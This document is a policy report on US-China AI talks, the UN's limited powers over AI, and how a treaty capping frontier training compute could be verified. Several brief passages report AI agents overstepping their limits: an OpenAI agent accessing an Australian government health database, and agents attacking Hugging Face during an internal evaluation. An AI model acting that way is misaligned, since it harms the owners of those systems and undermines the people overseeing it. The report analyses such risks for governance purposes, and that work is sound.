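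It is unclear whether the round of dialogue due in November took place. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. But a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the next round as set for that month. By 6 December, neither government appeared to have announced that the round had taken place. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have counted the conversations in Shenzhen as the round.

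### A test of agreement

States can agree about a dangerous technology to different degrees. They might agree on what the danger is, accept the same rule, be able to check that the other side keeps it, and face a penalty for breaking it. The ozone treaty had all four. The Biological Weapons Convention had the first two, but the Soviet Union exploited its lack of inspectors.

| Commitment | Shared diagnosis | Shared rule | Means of checking | Penalty |
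|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes, in general terms | No | No | No |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Partly | No | No | No |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Partly | Not until someone defines an incident | Each side reports on itself | No |
| Humans in major military decisions, 2026 | Yes | Yes, by Bessent's account | No | No |

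The United States and China partly agree on what the risks of AI are, but they have accepted a common rule only for nuclear launches and perhaps for other major military operations. They have no common rule for training frontier models, releasing them, or letting them do AI research, which are the activities that worry people who fear loss of control.

The military rules would be very hard to verify. An inspector would have to examine the software in another country's command system, and the owner could change it the next day. Verification may matter less for the rule against letting a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war, which is nearly self-enforcing because no president is eager to give up that decision. For the same reason, the rule is weak evidence that the two countries could agree on something that required more of them. As Scott Barrett argues of environmental treaties,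 states join most readily when a treaty requires little of them. The rule would be tested if one side came to fear an attack so fast that only an automated system could respond.

Each country could still punish the other informally by ending the talks or restricting trade, but such a threat only works if the other side can avoid the punishment by behaving well. The United States tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen summit, for reasons unrelated to whether China was keeping its promises on AI safety. Beijing would reasonably conclude that the controls will stay whatever it does, so they give it no reason to keep a promise.

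### What the two governments want

The Chinese government talks more about restraint than the American one does. Xi asked for human control of AI in both Washington and Shenzhen, while Trump talked mostly about winning. This does not show that China is the more cautious country, because it would have reason to call for safeguards even if its leaders were not worried at all. A developer seven months behind loses less from a worldwide slowdown than the leading developer does, and might even catch up.

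China's domestic policy is better evidence of its views on AI risk than officials' speeches. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to carry out security assessments and register with the internet regulator. These rules are binding, though officials designed them largely to control what chatbots say about politics. A 2025 framework that the regulator helped produce discusses loss of human control, but it is voluntary. Meanwhile, the government's "AI Plus" policy promotes the use of AI throughout the economy.

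China also encourages its companies to publish their models. In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, published in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Gu (2026) praise Kimi K3 as the world's largest open-source model, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They present its release as a contribution to global governance because it shares the benefits of AI with countries that cannot build their own. But anyone can download the model, and neither the developer nor Beijing can recall a downloaded copy or repair a flaw in every copy, which is hard to reconcile with keeping AI "always under human control". Washington sees such models as a threat in themselves. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Since Kimi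 K3 was much worse at hacking than the leading models, its successors are probably the greater danger.

American policy on AI risk has been mixed. On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden order that required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. His AI plan that July was titled *Winning the Race*. But the same plan gave CAISI, the government's testing centre, the job of evaluating frontier systems for national security risks, and in November 2026 Bessent said he expected to exchange "best practices" with China for testing advanced models before release. Washington has relied mostly on companies' voluntary cooperation to address frontier risk.

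The two governments could plausibly do more than exchange views on pre-release testing, since both already want some of it. In his *Caixin* article, Gilad Abiri proposes that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be a step from agreeing about the risks to agreeing on a rule. But the two countries test for different things. A Chinese censor and an American biosecurity expert could both support "safety testing" and still agree on almost none of the tests a model should have to pass.

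The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. In September, a foreign reporter suggested to Guo Jiakun that the new mechanism, with its narrow focus on safety and warnings, looked more like the American approach than China's broader one, and asked whether it could serve as a global framework (Sputnik, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026). Guo replied that China had always wanted the United Nations to be the main channel. He added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the new dialogue (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

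### Who disagrees at home

Bessent, the American official most closely associated with the talks, does not speak for everyone in the administration. He had publicly described differences between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though after Shenzhen he played them down and said everybody was following the president's instructions. The president has called fears about AI a "hoax", so officials who want to take the dialogue further cannot be sure of his support.

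Some former US officials support the talks because they think discussing safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The conservative Heritage Foundation expected less. After the Beijing summit, its *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition was unchanged, and that future meetings would manage tensions and test commitments without resolving the core conflicts.

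Public disagreement is harder to find in China, where the Communist Party limits it, but public commentary still varies in emphasis. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators said that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was winning, and they expected Washington to tighten its controls anyway. By contrast, an analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and said the May summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework.

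If former US officials tell a Hong Kong newspaper that safety talks are a good way to learn about Chinese vulnerabilities, Chinese officials will read it and may become warier of the talks. Soviet leaders worried in 1946 that inspectors would expose their weaknesses in the same way. Some of this risk would remain even if both sides were sincere, because talks about how models fail are useful to safety only if they reveal weaknesses.

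### What scientists have agreed

Scientists from the two countries have gone much further toward agreement than their governments. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior researchers from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, the Chinese computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

At their March 2024 meeting in Beijing, the participants proposed five "red lines". No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. None should unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things. In Venice that September, the participants warned that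 loss of control could be catastrophic for humanity. They asked states to agree on emergency preparations and to fund research into verification.

By the same test, these statements contain a clear diagnosis and a set of rules, and they at least recognise the need for a means of checking, but they have no force. They are also weaker evidence of agreement between the countries than the names suggest, because researchers who think loss of control is a fantasy would not have attended the Venice meeting or signed its warning. The statements do show that the gap between the governments does not come from a general Chinese or American way of thinking about AI, since people from both countries who worry about the same risks can write down the same rules in a few days.

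R. David Edelman has spent seven years in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he and Ryan Hass discuss the two countries' shared concern about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats. Such meetings, which diplomats call "track two", are usually valuable because participants can try out ideas without committing a government. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists discussed test bans and missile defences at the Pugwash conferences years before their governments signed treaties on them, though it is hard to say how much the conferences contributed.

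### Convergence or theatre?

One reason to take the official steps seriously is that they have progressed. The two governments agreed in May to talk, talked in September, then agreed on a channel, and in November apparently added a principle on military AI. The US administration did this within about six months, despite having come to office promising to win the AI race. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders' friendship.

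Talks alone could also help if the two governments are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, because regular contact can reduce each side's doubt about the other. They would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. The dialogue is therefore most valuable to people who think that the danger from AI is large and that both governments are coming to see it.

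Sceptics can point out that neither country has given up much, and that the three summits do not require any company in either country to change what it does. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Contact between the two countries also tends to break down when it would be most useful. China cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

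In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use precedents to study what makes such dialogues last. One is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They conclude that dialogues survive when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see practical or strategic value in them. China cancelled the maritime talks, along with others, in 2022, but they resumed in 2024, which suggests that regular meetings can at least recover from a crisis.

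By those standards the AI dialogue is fairly weak. Its subject, "risks and benefits", is very broad, and nobody has confirmed the only meeting the governments scheduled in September. The incident channel looks more promising because it is narrow and both countries would gain from avoiding a war over an accident. On balance, the steps seem to be more than show, but they only prepare for an agreement on frontier AI and do not yet amount to even a weak one.

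Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Reuters expected them to deal with tariff cuts and the trade truce. The names of the offices that will answer the incident channel, and a list of the events that require them to use it, would be more informative than a long communiqué on AI.

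## What can the United Nations do about AI when major powers disagree?

China says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, while the United States opposes any new global structure for it. Under the UN's founding treaty, the 1945 Charter, either country can block nearly every UN decision that would bind it, but neither can stop other countries from discussing AI there.

### What the Charter allows

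Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly can discuss almost any subject and recommend what states should do, but it can bind them only on the UN's own affairs, such as its budget. A state can ignore an Assembly resolution on AI without breaking any law, even if it voted for the resolution.

The Security Council has fifteen members. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, including the 178 that have no seat on it. A decision needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution can let it pass by abstaining. Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, so no single country can prevent a meeting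 about AI.

States have looked for ways round the veto. Under a 1950 resolution called Uniting for Peace, the General Assembly can recommend joint action, even military action, when a veto has stopped the Security Council from acting, but its recommendations are not binding. Since 2022 the Assembly has also met to debate each veto, which may embarrass the country that cast it. Abolishing the veto would require a Charter amendment ratified by all five permanent members.

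### The path to a binding rule

Suppose France drafted a Council resolution requiring every state to license the companies that train frontier models.

| Step | What it takes | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Put AI on the agenda | Nine votes, with no veto | Hardly anywhere, since the Council has already met on AI several times |
| Find that frontier AI threatens international peace | Nine votes and no veto | A permanent member says that AI is a commercial matter |
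| Require all states to license developers | Nine votes and no veto | A permanent member votes against, or bargains the duty down to a request |
| Put the duty into national law | Action by each government or legislature | The US Congress, or any other legislature, passes a weak law or none |
| Check that states comply | A committee or inspectors with a mandate from the Council | A permanent member vetoes the mandate or its renewal |
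| Punish a violator | Another resolution | The violator, or a friend of the violator, has a veto |

A finding of a threat to peace would probably be the easiest of these to defend legally. The Council has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a threat, and in 2014 it called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France has argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

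A permanent member that wants to avoid a public veto can also weaken a resolution by negotiating its wording. The Council normally creates a duty when it "decides" that states shall do something, but usually not when it "calls upon" or "encourages" them to do it.

A veto can end the monitoring of Security Council sanctions years after the Council imposes them. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that had monitored sanctions on North Korea since 2009. The sanctions stayed in force because ending them would require another vote, which any permanent member could veto. A Council rule on AI with no expiry date would be just as hard to repeal, so a government that cannot predict what AI will look like in five years has good reason to refuse such a rule, or at least to insist on an expiry date.

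The Assembly could instead call a conference to write a treaty. No state has a veto at such a conference unless the participants decide to work by consensus, but the treaty binds only the states that ratify it. States negotiated the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons this way, but no nuclear-armed state took part.

### The precedent of Resolution 1540

Most Security Council decisions concern a particular country or conflict, but the Council has occasionally set general duties for every state. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it adopted Resolution 1373, which required all states to make financing terrorism a crime.

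Resolution 1540 followed in April 2004, soon after the world learned that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had run a network selling nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. It forbids states to help private groups or individuals obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against attempts to obtain them, guard the relevant materials and control their export. A committee collects reports from governments and matches those that need help with those that offer it, but it cannot impose penalties. Almost every state has filed at least one report, though many still lack some of the required laws.

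No state had to ratify the resolution. Pakistan, then an elected member, had objected that the Council should not legislate for the world, but it voted in favour, and the resolution passed unanimously. The permanent members found it easy to accept because it restrained smugglers and terrorists but did not limit their own arsenals.

Resolution 1540 may already cover some misuse of AI. It requires states to prohibit non-state actors from making biological weapons or helping others make them, whether or not they use AI. But it doesn't require states to make companies test their models before release or protect the model weights from theft. The Security Council could add these duties in a similar resolution.

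An AI version of Resolution 1540, however, would apply to very different private actors. No government on the Security Council wanted terrorists to get nuclear weapons, but the companies that train frontier models are among the most valuable in the world, and their governments want them to beat their competitors. Such a resolution would require the United States to regulate its own leading industry under an international duty that it could not repeal alone.

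A resolution of this kind would therefore be most useful after the United States and China had agreed on a rule. The Council could then bind other states before they were able to build dangerous AI, without waiting for them to sign a treaty. But Russia, Britain and France also have vetoes. Russia, which has no frontier model to restrain, could block a rule that both leading powers wanted, or demand something in return for letting it pass.

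### The Council hears from the companies

France held the Security Council's rotating presidency in September 2026 and called a meeting on frontier AI for the 23rd. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. Britain had convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

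On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Unlike the July break-in at Hugging Face, this incident involved a foreign government, though a friendly one.

Four outsiders briefed the Council: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI. Bengio said that no country could contain the risks alone. He wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also called for governments to license frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

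Altman asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, and for secure channels for governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators to warn each other of new threats. He told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

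Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to verify each other's commitments, and global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. His essay, published eleven days earlier, had called for a slower pace, but he did not propose a speed limit to the Council. He may have judged that the United States would veto such a limit.

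Delangue worried more that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI. He suggested making companies share full records of their agents' actions, and he favoured open-source models. Such models are hard to reconcile with Bengio's licences, because a government that can withhold a licence from a developer has little control over a model that anyone can download. All four still wanted better incident reporting.

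The permanent members gave very different answers:

- France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI should not become more capable faster than people learn to understand and control it, and urged states to write common rules within the UN.
- Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that when Britain chaired the G20 in 2027 it would seek a single set of global safety standards.
- Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a new global structure. International dialogue, he warned, "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".
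- Russia's deputy ambassador wanted humans to control AI, but with each state deciding on the controls for itself.
- China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported the UN as the main channel and wanted developing countries to have more say.

*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports the American and British positions, and Xinhua reports those of all five permanent members. The United States and Russia both rejected the premise of a binding international rule, which either could have blocked alone, though Russia was willing to keep talking.

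China risked little by supporting the UN when an American veto was almost certain. Its support is probably sincere in one respect, since China has its own veto in the Council and many friends in the Assembly. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as "not opposed" to international oversight within the UN, which is fairly modest support. Fu called for better regulation, emergency cooperation and human control over final decisions in military uses of AI. But he also defended every country's right to choose its own AI products, encouraged open-source development and attacked exclusive technological blocs, according to Xinhua. China could follow all of this advice without slowing its own laboratories.

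### What the UN has recommended

No UN resolution or declaration on AI yet requires a state to test or limit a model. The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, adopted in March 2024, was a recommendation drafted by the United States on safe and trustworthy systems for sustainable development. In July the Assembly adopted a second recommendation, drafted by China, on helping poorer countries build up their AI capacity. The United States and China backed each other's resolutions, both of which left out military AI. In December the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI over the opposition of Russia and North Korea, but it too was a recommendation, and it mainly encouraged states to discuss the subject and send in their views.

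The Global Digital Compact, which world leaders adopted in September 2024, is a political commitment with no legal force. It led to the scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs and to an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Natorski finds that UN documents of this period, like those of other international bodies, describe AI as both inevitable and revolutionary, and set each danger against an opportunity. Governments that want to speed up AI and those that want to slow it down can both sign such a text, which helps explain why the resolutions passed so easily.

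American support depended on who was president. In December 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the Council's meeting on AI, and the British diplomat James Kariuki thanked the United States for its leadership and for the first Assembly resolution (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). Less than two years later, Kratsios warned the Council against global governance. The resolution was not binding, so the United States had no commitment to withdraw from.

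Other governments have become much more interested in AI. The Center on International Cooperation notes that AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022.

On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on states to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, with independent oversight. AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and minimum requirements for oversight. The article called international regulation little more than a pipe dream. The UN Charter lets a secretary-general bring threats to the Security Council's attention but not give orders to states, so his deadline is not binding.

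The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is also voluntary. It urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also wanted shared regional pools of AI chips and an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Countries with no frontier laboratory use a safety summit partly to ask for access to the technology, and a framework that ignored that request would have trouble getting their votes.

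Guterres repeated his appeal the next day at a Council debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of checking risks, and said that the states with the most capable AI had the greatest responsibility. Because he made these requests in a debate, they created no duties for anyone.

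Secretary-General António Guterres again asked states to start negotiating a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In 2023 he had called for them to finish the treaty by 2026. States may miss his new deadline too, and he won't be in office to press them, because he leaves at the end of December. The General Assembly appoints the next secretary-general on the Security Council's recommendation, so the United States and China can each veto a candidate who seems too keen on the treaty.

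### Bodies outside the UN

China has meanwhile created its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. These make up at least 28 of the 29, so almost none of the first signatories can have been Western. Xinhua reported that by 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, but the organisation was still being set up.

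An agreement of this kind binds the states that ratify it once it takes effect. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives WAICO's aims as cooperation, governance and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and Chinese officials stress practical help for developing countries. None of this limits what a laboratory can train. WAICO also does not include the United States, so it cannot supply the great-power agreement that the UN lacks.

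WAICO could compete with the UN for attention, although its founders promise to uphold the purposes of the Charter. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that a handful of countries could not govern AI, which his hosts could take as a reference to the United States.

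A group at the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, proposed a more detailed plan for the UN itself in November 2025. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work on *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. They argue that national or regional rules struggle to constrain a technology that crosses borders easily, and that the UN should be at the centre of a system with clear responsibilities and broad representation.

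The group was more international than WAICO's membership. It included contributors from British, German and Russian universities and from Alibaba and Tencent, but none from the leading American AI companies. Its report criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking. An American official would probably read the report as a Chinese negotiating position, even though technical proposals such as the common risk scale are sensible. The plan has no legal force unless states adopt it.

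The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has gone further by drawing up a binding treaty. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members. Signing it without ratifying it does not bind a state.

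Even for its parties, the convention does little about the worst risks. States may exempt activities that protect national security, and they can choose how to apply its principles to private companies. It generally does not cover research and development before a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of the danger from frontier AI could arise at that stage. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation.

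### Do recommendations harden into law?

Defenders of non-binding forums can argue that their declarations sometimes lead to treaties. In December 1963 the General Assembly adopted a declaration of legal principles for exploring outer space, and by 1967 most of those principles were in the Outer Space Treaty. Human rights law took longer, as the Universal Declaration of 1948 was a recommendation and the two main treaties based on it took effect only in 1976.

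Other norms have remained voluntary. In 2015 the Assembly endorsed eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, including one against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime. Governments' hackers have broken them repeatedly.

Outer space was different because the United States and the Soviet Union had both decided they could do without nuclear weapons in orbit. The General Assembly publicly formalized their agreement and brought in other countries, but it did not have to persuade either of them. If AI follows the same pattern, the UN's texts on it will become binding where the United States and China already want the same thing, and otherwise probably won't. Even four years would be a long time to wait for a rule on frontier models.

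Critics worry that the meetings replace action. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, observes that the UN designed many of its procedures in the era of telegrams. But a slow forum replaces action only if governments do less than they would have done without it, and it seems very unlikely that the Trump administration would have accepted a binding rule if the UN had held fewer meetings. The worry is more convincing for smaller states. A foreign ministry with two officials working on AI cannot follow the UN dialogue, WAICO and a series of summits while also helping to build a coalition that might act sooner. Poirier and Hoffman's finding that treaties from smaller forums tended to work better also supports this worry.

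Non-binding work is most useful when it settles details that a later rule would need, and incident reporting is the obvious candidate. The World Internet Conference group cites a rise in AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, but the count comes from an OECD monitor that relies on news coverage, so some of the increase may reflect growing press interest. If governments shared a definition of an AI incident, they could tell whether the danger was growing, and Washington and Beijing would know when to use the incident channel they agreed on two days after the September meeting.

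If the United States and China agreed on a definition of such incidents, the Security Council could require every state to make its developers report them, on the model of Resolution 1540, without limiting what anyone builds. Kratsios might still object. But a US veto would be harder to explain, because the resolution would ask other countries to report the kinds of incidents that the United States had already promised to report to China.

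## What would an agreement between major powers need in order to hold?

An agreement between the United States and China to limit frontier AI would have to be self-enforcing, since no court could make either comply. It would need rules clear enough for both to recognise a breach, verification fast enough to leave time for a response, a penalty that the injured side would be willing to impose, and gains that make staying in the agreement worthwhile for both.

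A ban on "dangerous AI" would soon fail, because the governments that signed it could argue indefinitely about which models were dangerous. A limit on the computing used to train a model is cruder, but it would give them less to argue about because it is a number.

The obvious penalty for cheating is that the other side resumes its own development. But a government that signed because it feared losing control of AI would increase that danger by resuming, so a cheater might bet that it would not. Lesser penalties, such as cutting off the supply of chips, are more credible.

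Governments gain more from restraint the more they fear losing control of AI, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues. Members of an agreement could also get benefits that outsiders do not, such as the right to buy advanced chips.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how fast verification has to be. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both pause AI development. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, because the leader is no longer making discoveries for it to copy. The leader has roughly that long to find out and respond. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later can go faster. One that starts after two years needs less than six months to reach the leader's level.

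As warning time shortens, more monitoring is needed, and eventually it costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. The payoffs are invented, so these figures are a better guide to which factors matter than to how long a real pause would last. Even so, they cast some doubt on Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause for five years from 2035.

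Gan also finds that a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. American chip controls may therefore make a pause easier to police, but they also make Beijing less willing to agree to one.

### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades.

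The central rule limits training compute, which they measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums a computer does.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

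Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover training runs smaller than some that developers have already completed. People could keep using existing models.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared building that inspectors could enter. Owners would keep their chips. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members could sell chips to each other but normally not to outsiders.

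Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, that would act only when both agree. A technical body under the Council would run the inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This emergency power is a sensible provision because AI changes faster than treaties can be changed. For Taiwan, which might be unable to sign, they suggest copying its arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, under which it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

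The MIRI draft is weakest on inspections of suspected secret sites, where the United States and China trust each other least. These inspections need the consent of the whole Council, so either country could veto one on its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its own spies and satellites. Scher and colleagues modelled the inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but there an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it. Even with that rule, no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

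The penalties escalate from sanctions to "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and air strikes on data centres. Members promise in advance not to treat a justified strike as aggression. That might work against a small state, but nobody could enforce the promise on a nuclear power whose data centres had been bombed. A member may leave with 12 months' notice if it first gives up or disables its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, which a government that had decided to race would hardly do.

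Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and that it would give away the American lead.

### Would anyone notice a violation?

Suppose a government secretly trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the draft allows. At the low numerical precision that many developers now use, an H100 can do almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume that the chips achieve half that rate. Each chip then does about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run takes about 11,700 chip-days.

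| H100s | Price of the chips in 2025 | Days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Could other countries find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 731 | Probably not |
| 100 | $3 million | 117 | Difficult |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 12 | Unclear |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 1.2 | Probably |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 0.1 | Yes |

The prices are scaled up from the figure for 16 chips and exclude the building and its equipment. The last column follows the judgements of Scher and colleagues.

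A thousand chips could therefore finish the run in 12 days, and nobody can be confident of finding them. Even at a site that satellites can see, the run might finish before inspectors arrived. Other countries can realistically detect only the hardware, before or after the run, so the draft tries to account for every sizeable cluster.

One such violation would not be a disaster, since the resulting model would probably be no better than models anyone can already download. The thousand chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which the largest training runs had passed by 2025, and ten thousand chips would need about four months. Setting the limit far below the level people fear gives the other side more time to notice a violation.

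### A fixed limit gets weaker

That safety margin shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train when the treaty starts could be matched with far less computing a few years later.

| Years later | FLOP for the same capability | Days on 100 H100s | Days on 16 H100s |
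|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 117 | 731 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 39 | 244 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 13 | 81 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 | 27 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.4 | 9 |

After a little over four years, developers could match a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP without breaking the limit of 10²⁴.

The parties could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. A limit of 16 H100s, divided by three every year, would fall in four years to a fifth of one H100, about what a top gaming card provides. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce limits on AI hardware, leaves consumer graphics cards to later research. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

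The MIRI draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could verify compliance with such a ban. Their task is easier because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and few people can advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and the group that matters most in the hundreds. Inspectors could interview many of them and track where they worked.

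An agreement becomes harder to verify once AI can do AI research. If a model that predates the treaty can do valuable research, banning large training runs is not enough, and inspectors also have to know what existing models are working on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such controls would be more invasive and might prove impossible. When they wrote in 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much, but by September 2026 Amodei was crediting AI with much of the acceleration in AI development.

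### What each side could see

Verification would start with each government declaring its clusters, including their locations, the number and type of chips, the chips' serial numbers and how they are connected. The other side would compare this declaration with sales records from the few companies that make AI chips and their memory, and ask about any chips missing from it. This would work better for new chips than for old ones. Smugglers have taken so many chips into China that even Beijing may not know where they all are.

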